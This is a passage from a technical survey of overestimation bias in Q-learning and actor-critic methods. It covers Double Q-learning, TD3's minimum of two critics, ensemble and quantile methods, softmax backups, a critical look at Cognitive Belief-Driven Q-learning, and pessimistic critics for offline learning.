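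Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first account of this effect. They assumed errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and proved that with $n$ actions a single backup overestimates by at most

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

on average. The bias reaches this limit when all the actions are equally good. It disappears when the best action is so far ahead that errors cannot change the ranking. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in board games, where few are.

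Adding the same amount to every value would do no harm, because the ranking of actions would stay the same. But on the way to a distant goal, discounting makes the values of neighbouring steps almost equal, so a small overestimate can reverse their order. In one study's calculation for a path of 60 steps, with five actions per state and a final reward of 1, Q-learning should be expected to fail once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.009. In the same study's tests with a simulated robot, one type of network often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

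### Double Q-learning

The maximum does two jobs with the same noisy numbers: it selects an action and supplies that action's value. An action that wins because of a lucky error therefore also gets an inflated value. Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), separated the two jobs by keeping two tables, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. At each step the agent picks one table at random to update. If it picks $Q_A$, the target is

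$$r + \gamma\,Q_B(s',a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')$$

Since the tables learn from different steps, a chance overestimate in $Q_A$ is unrelated to the error in $Q_B$. The average target for the ten worthless actions is now correct.

When the actions differ in value, however, the method can underestimate. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, again with errors of variance 1. The first table picks the wrong action 24% of the time, so the second table's estimate averages 0.76. A single table would give 1.20. Van Hasselt proved that the double estimate is never too high on average, and that it is too low whenever the first table has some chance of picking an inferior action. (The proof treats the estimates as unbiased, which in practice they are not, because each table's targets come from the other.)

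His most striking example is roulette. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing and receive $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning with a learning rate of $1/n$ valued every bet at more than $22. With a learning rate that decreased more slowly, it still valued them at more than $9. Double Q-learning got close to the true values much sooner. Even an initial value of $0 would have been optimistic for these bets, so the inflated values do not direct the agent towards anything it has yet to learn.

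In a small grid world with random rewards, Double Q-learning found much better policies than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly more accurate. Good decisions depend on the ranking of the actions, which can improve without the values becoming accurate.

The usual version of double Q-learning for neural networks is Double DQN, which selects the next action with the main network and evaluates it with the target network. The target network is an older copy of the main network, so their errors are related. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) instead trains two Q-functions, as the original algorithm did, and each uses the other for its targets. Across 57 Atari games, this method overestimated less than Double DQN and performed better in aggregate.

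### The minimum of two critics

A robot that can apply any force to its joints has infinitely many actions, so it cannot compare them all. Actor-critic methods instead train a policy network, the actor, to output actions that get a high value from a Q-network, the critic. These methods don't compute an explicit maximum, but training still moves the actor towards actions whose values the critic overestimates.

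Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved under some assumptions that this produces overestimation, and measured it on simulated robots. Double DQN's remedy hardly helped, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks are nearly identical. Their algorithm, TD3, instead trains two critics from different starting weights and gives both the target

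$$r + \gamma \min\left(Q_1^-(s',a'),\,Q_2^-(s',a')\right)$$

where $a'$ is the actor's choice plus a little noise. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics. The table shows average returns after a million steps, over ten runs, on four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Only the rule for the target differs between rows.

| Target | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
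| Minimum of two critics (TD3) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| No minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Taking the minimum greatly improved scores on three tasks, most of all on Ant, a four-legged robot. On HalfCheetah, the agent scored slightly higher without it.

Soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind the baselines in the DEVOTE experiments, uses the same minimum. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as part of the algorithm. The minimum tends to make the values too low, but the tutorial argues that underestimation is usually less dangerous than overestimation. Underestimation may slow the actor's improvement, whereas overestimation can drive the actor towards actions that only appear good.

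### The minimum as an uncertainty penalty

The minimum of two numbers equals their mean minus half their absolute difference:

$$\min(Q_1,Q_2) = \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2} - \frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}$$

If two critics estimate 6 and 14, the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 4 (half the difference), and the minimum is 6. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) points out that the minimum is therefore the estimate $\mu + \beta\sigma$ with $\beta = -1$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. By taking the minimum, TD3 and soft actor-critic treat the disagreement between their two critics as epistemic uncertainty and always subtract one standard deviation from the mean.

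Two networks give a very rough measure of uncertainty. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the penalty, which is half the absolute difference between their estimates, has a standard deviation of about 76% of its mean. In practice the errors are not independent, because both networks learn from the same targets and the same replay buffer, so they can produce similar wrong estimates. The penalty also enters every backup, so standard deviations add up along a path. Summed exploration bonuses have the same flaw, except that they raise the value estimates instead of lowering them.

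### Maxmin Q-learning

The degree of pessimism becomes adjustable with more critics. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, keep $N$ estimates of each Q-value and use the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i(s',a')$$

Under the same assumptions as Thrun and Schwartz, they derived the exact bias for equally good actions. For ten actions, it works out as follows, in multiples of $\gamma\varepsilon$:

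| Number of estimates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.19 | −0.004 | −0.40 |

Four estimates would almost exactly remove the bias here. With only two actions, using two estimates is already slightly too pessimistic. The right number depends on the problem, and in practice the agent doesn't know how large its errors are or how close together the true values are.

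Removing the overestimation bias is not always desirable. Lan and colleagues built a small problem in which the agent either stops with a reward of 0 or enters a state with eight actions, whose rewards vary widely around the same mean. When that mean was 0.1, entering was the better choice, and Q-learning learned this fastest because its overestimates led the agent to enter. Double Q-learning wrongly settled on stopping. When the mean was −0.1, the order reversed and Double Q-learning was fastest. Each result is an average over 5,000 runs.

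Maxmin did better when rewards were very noisy. On the mountain car task, where the usual reward is −1 per step, all the methods performed similarly when little noise was added to the reward. When the noise had a standard deviation of 50, Q-learning could not reach the goal within 5,000 steps, while Maxmin remained much more stable.

### Randomized ensembled double Q-learning

In Maxmin, adding estimates to average out noise also makes the agent more pessimistic. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) controls noise and pessimism separately. Its algorithm, REDQ, trains ten critics. For each update it draws two at random, uses the smaller of their estimates in the target, and trains all ten on that target. The actor maximises the average of all ten.

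For the tabular version, Chen and colleagues proved that the expected bias of a backup depends on how many critics the agent draws, but not on how many it has in total. Drawing two from ten gives the same expected bias as drawing two from a hundred, though the larger ensemble gives a steadier average. The number drawn can also be a fraction on average, such as 1.5 if the agent uses one critic in half of its updates and two in the rest.

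The steadier average lets the agent learn more from each step. REDQ makes 20 updates per step in the environment, compared with one in standard soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic with 20 updates per step did poorly on Ant and Humanoid, and its bias fluctuated and differed greatly between states. Averaging the critics without taking a minimum worked better but learned more slowly than REDQ. Taking the minimum over the whole ensemble failed on Ant with more than three critics, because the negative bias accumulated until learning became unstable.

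On four MuJoCo tasks with five seeds, REDQ learned much faster than standard soft actor-critic. It also outscored MBPO, a leading method that learns a model of the environment. Averaged over the tasks, REDQ's score was 1.4 times MBPO's halfway through training and 1.1 times MBPO's at the end. MBPO took about 75% longer to run.

### Truncated quantile critics

Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, object that taking the minimum discards every estimate except the lowest and offers only coarse control of the bias. In their method, each of five critics predicts a return distribution with 25 atoms. To form a target, the agent pools the 125 atoms for the next state and drops the highest few, typically ten. If one critic greatly overestimates, most of the dropped atoms will be its own.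 The actor maximises the mean of all the atoms to avoid applying the correction twice.

| Average return, 10 seeds | TD3 | Soft actor-critic | Truncated quantile critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,310 | 2,860 | 3,710 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,120 | 12,410 | 18,090 |
| Walker2d | 5,110 | 5,760 | 7,030 |
| Ant | 5,680 | 6,160 | 8,010 |
| Humanoid | 5,400 | 7,760 | 9,540 |

The lead is statistically significant on every task except Hopper. But the new agent also had more and larger critics and took over three times as long to train as soft actor-critic, and the team chose the number of dropped atoms separately for each task. The best number per critic was five on Hopper, two on three other tasks and zero on HalfCheetah, where TD3 had also done without its minimum. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists this sensitivity to the task as a weakness of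 the method.

Truncation penalises randomness in returns as well as the agent's ignorance of them. If returns are normally distributed and the agent knows the distribution exactly, dropping the top 8% still lowers the mean by about 0.16 standard deviations. Kuznetsov and colleagues intended the correction to depend on the spread of returns, but acknowledged that little was known about how that spread relates to overestimation.

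### Why a fixed penalty can hinder exploration

Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation fairly harmless because the actor avoids actions with low estimated values, so the error does not spread. But an agent that avoids an action never learns that its estimate was too low. The pessimistic agent in the first section, which passed over the action with the higher mean because it knew little about it, would keep avoiding that action.

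Ciosek and colleagues call this problem pessimistic underexploration. If the lower estimate has a false peak, the actor concentrates its actions around that peak and stops sampling the more distant actions that would expose the mistake. They also note that an actor with symmetric noise explores equally in all directions. Because the actor changes gradually, about half of that noise leads back to actions it has recently tried.

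Their optimistic actor-critic keeps the minimum for training and uses a separate policy to collect data. At each step, this second policy shifts the actor's average action in the direction that most increases $\mu + \beta\sigma$, now with a positive $\beta$. A limit on the shift keeps the second policy close to the actor. The optimistic estimates never enter a backup, so they cannot inflate the values directly. The extra computation is negligible because the two critics already exist.

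On Humanoid, with four updates per step, optimistic actor-critic scored 5,033 ± 147 and soft actor-critic scored 4,586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals). The gain is about 10%, although the two agents updated their target networks at slightly different rates. The improvement was smaller on Ant and absent on Walker2d, and the HalfCheetah runs varied too much to tell. Shifting the exploring policy towards a high minimum estimate instead of a high optimistic one reduced performance on Humanoid but changed little elsewhere.

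### Adjusting the degree of pessimism

Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (Moskovitz et al., 2021) adjusts the degree of pessimism, $\beta$, during training. A multi-armed bandit picks one of a few preset values for each episode and comes to favor those after which the return improves. The agent can therefore be more pessimistic on Ant than on HalfCheetah without being tuned for each task.

*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticises the feedback as slow and misleading. The agent receives only one signal per episode, which limits how many degrees of pessimism it can compare, and an immediate improvement in return does not necessarily mean that the agent is learning well. In the paper's tests on Walker and Ant, moderate pessimism helped, but the method failed to find it. The paper's own rule estimates the current bias and adjusts the penalty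 after every update. This rule also did better on three other tasks with the rest of the algorithm unchanged. These comparisons come from a paper that proposes a competing method.

### Is the minimum still necessary?

A penalty for overestimation is useful only if the critic overestimates, which depends partly on the network. For *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024), Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues trained more than 15,000 agents to test which components of soft actor-critic still help when the critic is larger. The resulting agent, BRO, has critics with about five million parameters, roughly seven times the usual number. It normalises the outputs of each layer, keeps the weights small and periodically resets the networks. It drops the penalty by using the mean of the two critics instead of their minimum, and it explores with a separate optimistic policy, as optimistic actor-critic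 does.

BRO reached at least 80% of the maximum score on 33 of 40 difficult control tasks, compared with 18 for a strong version of soft actor-critic, with ten seeds per task. In tests that changed one component at a time, restoring the minimum over the two critics' estimates was among the three most damaging changes, along with shrinking the critic and making fewer updates per step. Removing the optimistic policy reduced performance by only about 10%. Dropping the minimum helped most early in training and with smaller critics.

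Dropping the minimum is safe only if something else keeps the values under control. The team tested BRO without the minimum, using three critic architectures, on tasks where a simulated dog has to stand, walk, trot or run.

| Critic network | Final return | Average Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| BRO's own, with layer normalisation | 764 | 58 |
| Spectral normalisation | 74 | 154 |
| Plain | 167 | 120,000 |

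The values exploded with a plain network. But the spectral network had only moderately inflated values and still got the lowest return, so overestimation cannot be the only reason training fails on these tasks.

Later results support keeping the minimum in more conventional agents. *ADDQ* (2025) tested several targets in a version of soft actor-critic with quantile critics. On MuJoCo tasks, the minimum far outperformed a single critic, Double Q-learning, and the paper's own method, which mixes the first two according to the state and action. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) extends the minimum to return distributions by using the whole distribution from the critic with the lower mean. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) replaces the minimum with a more moderate target, based on a loss that weights positive and negative errors differently.

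The results from BRO and *ADDQ* are compatible, because their critics differ in much more than the target. Together they suggest using the minimum by default with standard critics, and testing the mean when the critics are large and well regularised. This advice applies to agents that continue to collect data, since the case for a penalty is stronger with a fixed dataset.

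## Replacing the maximum with a belief over actions

A learner can also reduce overestimation bias by no longer relying on the highest estimate alone. The agent gives every action in the next state a probability $b(a'|s')$ and uses the average value in its target:

$$r + \gamma\sum_{a'} b(a'|s')\,Q(s',a')$$

Q-learning is the special case that gives the highest-valued action a probability of 1. The other methods differ in where the probabilities come from, and in most of them the probabilities do not depend on how much data the agent has.

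### Expected SARSA

SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next. Suppose the next state offers two actions with values 10 and 6, and the agent takes the first 80% of the time. SARSA uses 10 in about 80% of its updates and 6 in the rest. Expected SARSA uses the average, 9.2, every time. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa*, van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues show that this lowers the variance of the updates, which allows higher learning rates and faster learning. In a deterministic environment the variance is zero, so a learning rate of 1 works.

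These probabilities describe the agent's own behavior, which it knows exactly. An $\epsilon$-greedy agent with $\epsilon = 0.4$ picks the worse of two actions 20% of the time, so if the values 10 and 6 are right, the state is worth 9.2 to it. That value is too low for an agent that will later stop exploring.

### Softmax averages and soft Q-learning

A softmax gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\tau Q(s',a')}$. The inverse temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favor high values. At $\tau = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\tau$ grows the probability-weighted average of the values approaches the maximum. For two actions with values 10 and 6, $\tau = 0.35$ gives probabilities of about 0.8 and 0.2.

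An ordinary backup brings two tables of Q-values closer together, but a softmax backup can fail to do so at some temperatures, so repeating it may not lead to a single answer. In *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, Song, Parr and Carin (2018) proved that the values still stay within a limited distance below $Q^*$, and that this distance shrinks exponentially as $\tau$ grows. Their proof covers exact backups on tables.

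They then replaced the maximum in the targets of two deep agents and left everything else unchanged, including the $\epsilon$-greedy exploration. The table shows average test scores for Double DQN on three of the six Atari games, with five seeds.

| Inverse temperature | 1 | 5 | 10 | Ordinary Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 3,477 | 10,266 | 6,588 | 5,524 |
| Breakout | 313 | 351 | 304 | 285 |
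| Seaquest | 272 | 2,701 | 6,254 | 5,695 |

Some smoothing helped in all six games, but the best amount varied, and too much ruined the agent on Seaquest. Smoothing raised the plain deep Q-network's score on Asterix from 197 to 8,868. The gains in that comparison are somewhat inflated because the team reported the best of three temperatures for each game, while the maximum has no temperature to tune. Gradually raising $\tau$ during training did not produce better policies. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement from smoothing to less overestimation and less noisy training.

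Soft Q-learning uses the same probabilities for a different purpose. In the version by Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, the agent earns a bonus at every step for keeping its policy random, in proportion to the policy's entropy. With a finite number of actions, the value of the next state is

$$V(s') = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\sum_{a'} e^{\tau Q(s',a')}$$

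which equals the softmax average plus the entropy bonus. In the example the average is 9.2 and the bonus is 1.44, so the target uses 10.64, which is more than the maximum. Soft Q-learning is therefore not a remedy for overestimation. It optimises a different objective, under which an agent with several good options is better off than an agent with one. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted agents to learn all the ways of performing a task, and in tests with simulated swimming and walking robots this improved exploration and gave later training a better starting point.

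Mellowmax, a third variant, averages the exponentials in the formula instead of summing them. For two actions, this lowers the result by $\log(2)/\tau$, here from 10.64 to 8.64. Unlike the softmax average, mellowmax always brings two tables closer together. In the same Atari tests, it also beat the maximum in all six games, but scored clearly higher than softmax only on Asterix. *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator* (2020) warns that mellowmax may smooth too much and proposes a weighted version that stays closer to the maximum.

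### Smoothed Q-learning

Barber's *Smoothed Q-learning* (2023) leaves the choice of probabilities open. They can come from, for example, a softmax or a "clipped" maximum, which gives the best-looking action a probability of $1-\delta$ and divides $\delta$ equally among the others. With $\delta = 0.2$, the values 10 and 6 again average 9.2. The probabilities are used only in the update, so the agent can explore with any policy.

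Barber proved that the method converges to $Q^*$ if the smoothing fades to zero. If the action with the highest estimated value has probability $1-\delta_t$ at step $t$, the average falls short of the maximum by at most $\delta_t$ times the gap between the highest and lowest values, which is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 in the example. An ordinary backup multiplies the largest error in the table by at most $\gamma$ on average. A smoothed backup does the same and adds an error of at most $\gamma\delta_t$ times that gap. This extra error vanishes as $\delta_t$ goes to zero, so the usual proof for Q-learning applies. With a constant $\delta$, the agent converges to values below $Q^*$ wherever the actions differ in value.

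A natural schedule would smooth heavily after a few visits and hardly at all after many, but Barber left rules based on visit counts to future work.

### How Cognitive Belief-Driven Q-learning works

Cognitive Belief-Driven Q-learning (CBDQ) adds a memory of past actions to the smoothed backup. In *Mimicking Human Intuition*, Gu, Qiao and Jiang (2025) describe it as part of a wider framework modeled on human learning. They first published the algorithm in 2024 and extended it to policy-based agents in the 2025 revision, a workshop paper.

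The algorithm divides the states into categories, each containing states that are close together by some measure of distance. It then works as follows:

1. After each action, the agent finds the category $C_k$ of the current state and adds one to that category's count for the action.
2. Dividing the counts by their total gives the frequencies $P_k(a)$, the share of the time the agent has chosen each action in that category.
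3. For the next state, the agent computes reward-based probabilities $q_t(a|s')$ from its current Q-values, for instance with a softmax.
4. It mixes the two with a weight $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 and uses the mixture in the target:

$$b_t(a|s') = (1-\beta_t)\,q_t(a|s') + \beta_t\,P_k(a)$$

Suppose the next values are 10 and 6, the reward-based probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the agent has chosen both actions equally often in this category, and $\beta_t$ is 0.5.

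| | First action | Second action | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the next state | 10 | 6 | |
| Maximum only | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Reward-based probabilities | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9.2 |
| Category frequencies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Mixture | 0.65 | 0.35 | 8.6 |

With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 8.6 = 8.74. Q-learning's target would be 10.

As written, the formula takes the frequencies from the current state's category but applies them to actions in the next state. This makes no difference while the agent stays within a category. When it moves into another category, such as from a straight road to a junction, it would value the junction's actions partly by how often it chose them on the straight road.

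Gu and colleagues give two reasons for the design. First, people consider more than the best outcome when they evaluate an option, and in subjective expected utility theory they weight outcomes by personal probabilities. Second, people learn quickly because they sort experiences into categories and reuse what worked in similar situations, whereas a standard agent learns from each state more or less separately. The second reason is plausible for large state spaces, since a driver who has handled fifty roundabouts should not have to learn the next one from scratch. But the categories pass on only how often the agent chose each action, not how well the action turned out.

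### Does the belief represent uncertainty?

Gu and colleagues present the mixture as a way to account for uncertainty, which they think the maximum neglects. They acknowledge that their "belief" is only a probability distribution over actions, not a Bayesian posterior. Like the belief about which coin is better in the first section, it leaves out how much evidence the agent has, so frequencies of 0.5 and 0.5 affect the update the same way after ten visits as after ten thousand.

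A belief over actions can reflect the amount of evidence if the agent derives it from beliefs about the actions' values. The weighted estimator does this. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) explains that the estimator weights each action by the probability that its mean is the highest. It models each mean with a normal distribution whose variance is the sample variance divided by the number of samples. Suppose the estimates are again 10 and 6, and individual returns have a standard deviation of 8.

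| Visits to each action | Probability that the first is best | Weighted estimate | CBDQ mixture from the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 87% | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 99.98% | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 10.0 | 8.6 |

The weighted estimator corrects the maximum's bias most when there is little evidence about which action is better, and stops correcting once the better action is clear. Its bias always lies between those of the maximum and the double estimator behind Double Q-learning. For two actions whose true value is 0 and whose estimates have independent errors of variance 1, the average estimate is 0.56 with the maximum, 0.40 with the weighted estimator and 0 with the double estimator. No formula can remove the bias in every case, because for some distributions, including the normal, no unbiased estimator of the highest mean exists (*Deep Reinforcement Learning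 with Weighted Q-Learning*, 2020).

*Assumed Density Filtering Q-learning* (2017) uses a similar weighting in a full Bayesian update. Its agent keeps a normal distribution for every Q-value and weights each next action by the probability that it is the best. The drawback of the weighted estimator is that computing its weights requires an integral for every action. Researchers still use a deep version as a baseline, for instance in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), whose method lies between the maximum and the double estimator.

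Gu and colleagues also list a "Bayesian" way to compute the reward-based probabilities. The agent represents its belief about rewards as a normal distribution that narrows with more observations. But the action probabilities depend only on the mean of that distribution, so two beliefs with the same mean and very different widths lead to the same target.

### A correction that applies everywhere

A weighted average can never exceed the maximum, so the mixture lowers the target whether or not the estimates are too high. Sometimes this helps. With the ten worthless actions from the previous section, for example, mixing in equal frequencies with $\beta = 0.5$ at least halves the bias. But if the values 10 and 6 are exact, the next state is worth 10, and 8.6 is too low. If the same gap of 4 recurs with the same probabilities at every step of a long path, the shortfall accumulates to 12.6 at a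 discount factor of 0.9.

Errors of this kind can change decisions because they are larger in some states than in others. Suppose one state offers actions worth 10 and 0, and another offers two actions worth 8. The first is better for an agent that can choose. Even if the reward-based probabilities put all their weight on the best action, an agent using equal action frequencies and $\beta = 0.5$ values the first state at 7.5 and the second at 8, so it heads for the second. That choice would be sensible if the agent picked the worthless action a quarter of the time, but the Q-learning version of CBDQ acts $\epsilon$-greedily, and its exploration rate fell to 1% in the experiments.

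### When it converges

The convergence proof for CBDQ follows Barber's and also requires the probability of the best action to approach 1. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that CBDQ finds the optimal values only under specific conditions, but their definition lets $\beta_t$ settle at any value between 0 and 1. If it settles above 0, the frequencies must also concentrate on the best action.

They may do so in a category where the same action is best everywhere, since early random choices make up an ever smaller share of the total. They cannot if the category contains states that call for different actions. For example, if a category contains two junctions that the agent visits equally often, and a left turn is best at one and a right turn at the other, even an agent that drives perfectly will have a frequency of 0.5 for each turn. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.5, the best action's probability never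 rises above 0.75, and the values stay too low permanently. Finer categories would reduce the problem, but they would also leave less experience to share, and sharing experience was the reason for having categories. Letting $\beta_t$ fall to zero would restore the guarantee.

In the general algorithm, the agent also draws its actions from the mixture and then counts them, which creates a feedback loop that the Q-learning version avoids. A habit formed early by chance makes the same choice more likely later, whatever its rewards, and only the reward-based part of the mixture can counteract it.

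### The versions for continuous actions

Counting works only if the agent has a finite list of actions. For robots, Gu and colleagues replace the frequencies with a bell curve over actions for each category, and combine it with soft actor-critic (as CBDSAC) and proximal policy optimization (as CBDPPO). After each round, the agent updates the curve from the actions in that category:

$$\mu' = \frac{\sigma^2\mu_{\text{obs}} + \sigma_{\text{obs}}^2\,\mu}{\sigma^2+\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}, \qquad \sigma'^2 = \frac{\sigma^2\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}$$

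Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the old mean and variance, and the subscript marks those of the new data. This belief does depend on the amount of data. If it starts with a variance of 1 and each round of data has a variance of 1, the variance falls to 0.09 after ten rounds. But neither formula includes rewards, so the agent becomes just as certain about which action is typical in the category whether those actions went well or badly.

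### The experiments

The 2024 experiments compared CBDQ with the deep Q-network, Double DQN, PPO and a dueling network, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. The tasks were four standard control problems and driving in the MetaDrive simulator, where a car has to get through combinations of roundabouts, ramps and intersections. Each agent trained for 2 million steps with three seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the total reward. It leaves out the dueling network, which came last among the Q-learning agents on all but one task.

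| Task | CBDQ | Deep Q-network | Double DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 470 ± 20 | 295 ± 16 | 222 ± 20 | 427 ± 17 |
| Acrobot | −81 ± 13 | −87 ± 14 | −101 ± 21 | −500 ± 0 |
| Car racing | 819 ± 29 | 725 ± 37 | 788 ± 38 | 272 ± 27 |
| Lunar lander | 158 ± 46 | 92 ± 70 | 73 ± 56 | 89 ± 70 |
| Driving, map 1 | 130 ± 52 | 105 ± 42 | 101 ± 39 | 75 ± 18 |
| Driving, map 2 | 118 ± 23 | 117 ± 15 | 29 ± 7 | 89 ± 20 |
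| Driving, map 3 | 189 ± 60 | 82 ± 30 | 186 ± 56 | 157 ± 48 |
| Driving, map 4 | 233 ± 84 | 221 ± 40 | 81 ± 24 | 165 ± 52 |

CBDQ has the highest mean in every row, but its lead over the best rival is more than twice the standard error of the difference only on Cartpole. It also came first in eight other driving tests that varied traffic density or accident probability. In light traffic it scored 443, compared with 273 for the deep Q-network. CBDQ is unlikely to have come first in all sixteen tests by luck, even with three seeds each.

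The comparison is less informative about the cause. Some baselines did suspiciously badly. PPO scored −500 on Acrobot, which means it never swung the arm up to the required height and suggests poor tuning. All the Q-learning agents shared one set of parameters, which is even-handed but doesn't ensure that each agent performs at its best. There may also be a reporting error, because CBDQ, the deep Q-network and Double DQN each have the same mean and standard deviation, to two decimals, at an accident probability of 0.3 as at 0.5. Running more seeds would have been easy on the simplest tasks, where training took less than half an hour on one consumer graphics card.

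The 2025 revision adds Atari games and MuJoCo robots, again with three seeds. Gu and colleagues report that their agents learned from less data and reached higher final returns with both discrete and continuous actions.

Gu and colleagues report no ablation that separates the effect of the smoothing from that of the categories. They could have set $\beta$ to 0, which turns CBDQ into smoothed Q-learning, and attributed any further gain from a positive $\beta$ to the category frequencies. Song and colleagues had already improved both the deep Q-network and Double DQN by changing only the maximum, so smoothing alone might account for all of CBDQ's lead over those two agents.

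## Conservative value estimates for learning from fixed data

In offline learning, the agent has to learn a better policy from a fixed dataset, such as the logs of an older controller. It cannot act to test its value estimates, so overestimates remain unless the algorithm lowers them.

### Why errors grow when no new data arrives

Q-learning's target uses the highest estimate in the next state, even if it belongs to an action that the dataset never shows. Suppose the records for a state contain only action A, correctly valued at 10, and the network outputs 14 for action B, which is really worth 2. The target then uses the 14. An online agent would soon try B and correct the estimate, but an offline agent has no data on B to correct it with, and backups spread the error to earlier states.

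Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, describe a vicious cycle in policy training. The policy moves towards actions whose values are overestimated, which takes it away from the behavior in the dataset and into regions where the estimates are even less reliable.

The values can also grow without limit, because a network that raises its estimate for a recorded action usually raises it for similar unseen actions too. Suppose the reward is always 0, the discount factor is 0.99, and the network always values some unseen action 2 higher than the recorded one. Repeated backups then push the recorded action's value towards 198. If the network instead always values the unseen action 2% higher, each backup multiplies a positive value by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, so it doubles about every 71 backups. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues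 (2024) report such growth in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained an agent with two critics on recordings of a simulated walking robot. Its average Q-value reached about $3 \times 10^{11}$, and it scored 0.19 on a scale where an expert scores 100.

A larger dataset does not help if it lacks the same actions as the smaller one. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of a machine that wears out over ten states. In the paper's calculation, a cautious operator replaces the machine from the sixth state on, and a risk-seeking operator only from the ninth. The cautious operator's logs therefore contain few examples of running a badly worn machine, however long they are.

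### SAC-N and EDAC: the minimum of many critics

TD3 and soft actor-critic already use the lower of two estimates in their targets. An, Moon and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021), extended this to $N$ critics. Their SAC-N agent gives every critic the target

$$r + \gamma\left(\min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i^-(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\right)$$

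where $a'$ is an action drawn from the current policy $\pi$, and the last term is soft actor-critic's bonus for random behavior. The actor also maximises the minimum, which is far below the critics' mean wherever missing data makes them disagree.

If the critics' estimates are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the minimum is below the mean by a multiple of $\sigma$ that depends only on $N$:

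| Number of critics | 2 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average penalty, in multiples of $\sigma$ | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 3.04 |

The penalty grows so slowly with the number of critics that strong pessimism requires a very large ensemble. An and colleagues tested SAC-N on D4RL, a benchmark of fixed datasets, mostly from simulated robots. SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics for Hopper, a one-legged robot.

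Their second agent, EDAC, makes the critics disagree more, so that fewer are enough. It adds a term to the loss that penalises critics for having similar slopes with respect to the action:

$$\eta\sum_{i<j}\cos\left(\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\,\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when two slopes point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the term. Suppose two critics both estimate that a recorded action is worth 10, and the agent considers an unseen action 0.5 units away. If both critics have a slope of 3, both estimate 11.5 for the unseen action, so the minimum is 11.5 and the agent wrongly prefers it. If the slopes are 3 and −3, the estimates are 11.5 and 8.5, so the minimum is 8.5 and the agent keeps the recorded action. EDAC needed fewer than 50 critics on the Hopper tasks and scored marginally better than SAC-N.

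### MSG: should critics share their targets?

In SAC-N, all the critics learn from the same target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, in *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022), argue against this. In their method, MSG, each critic learns from its own target, as the ensemble members with randomized priors do:

$$r + \gamma\,Q_k^-(s',a')$$

The penalty enters only when the agent chooses its policy.

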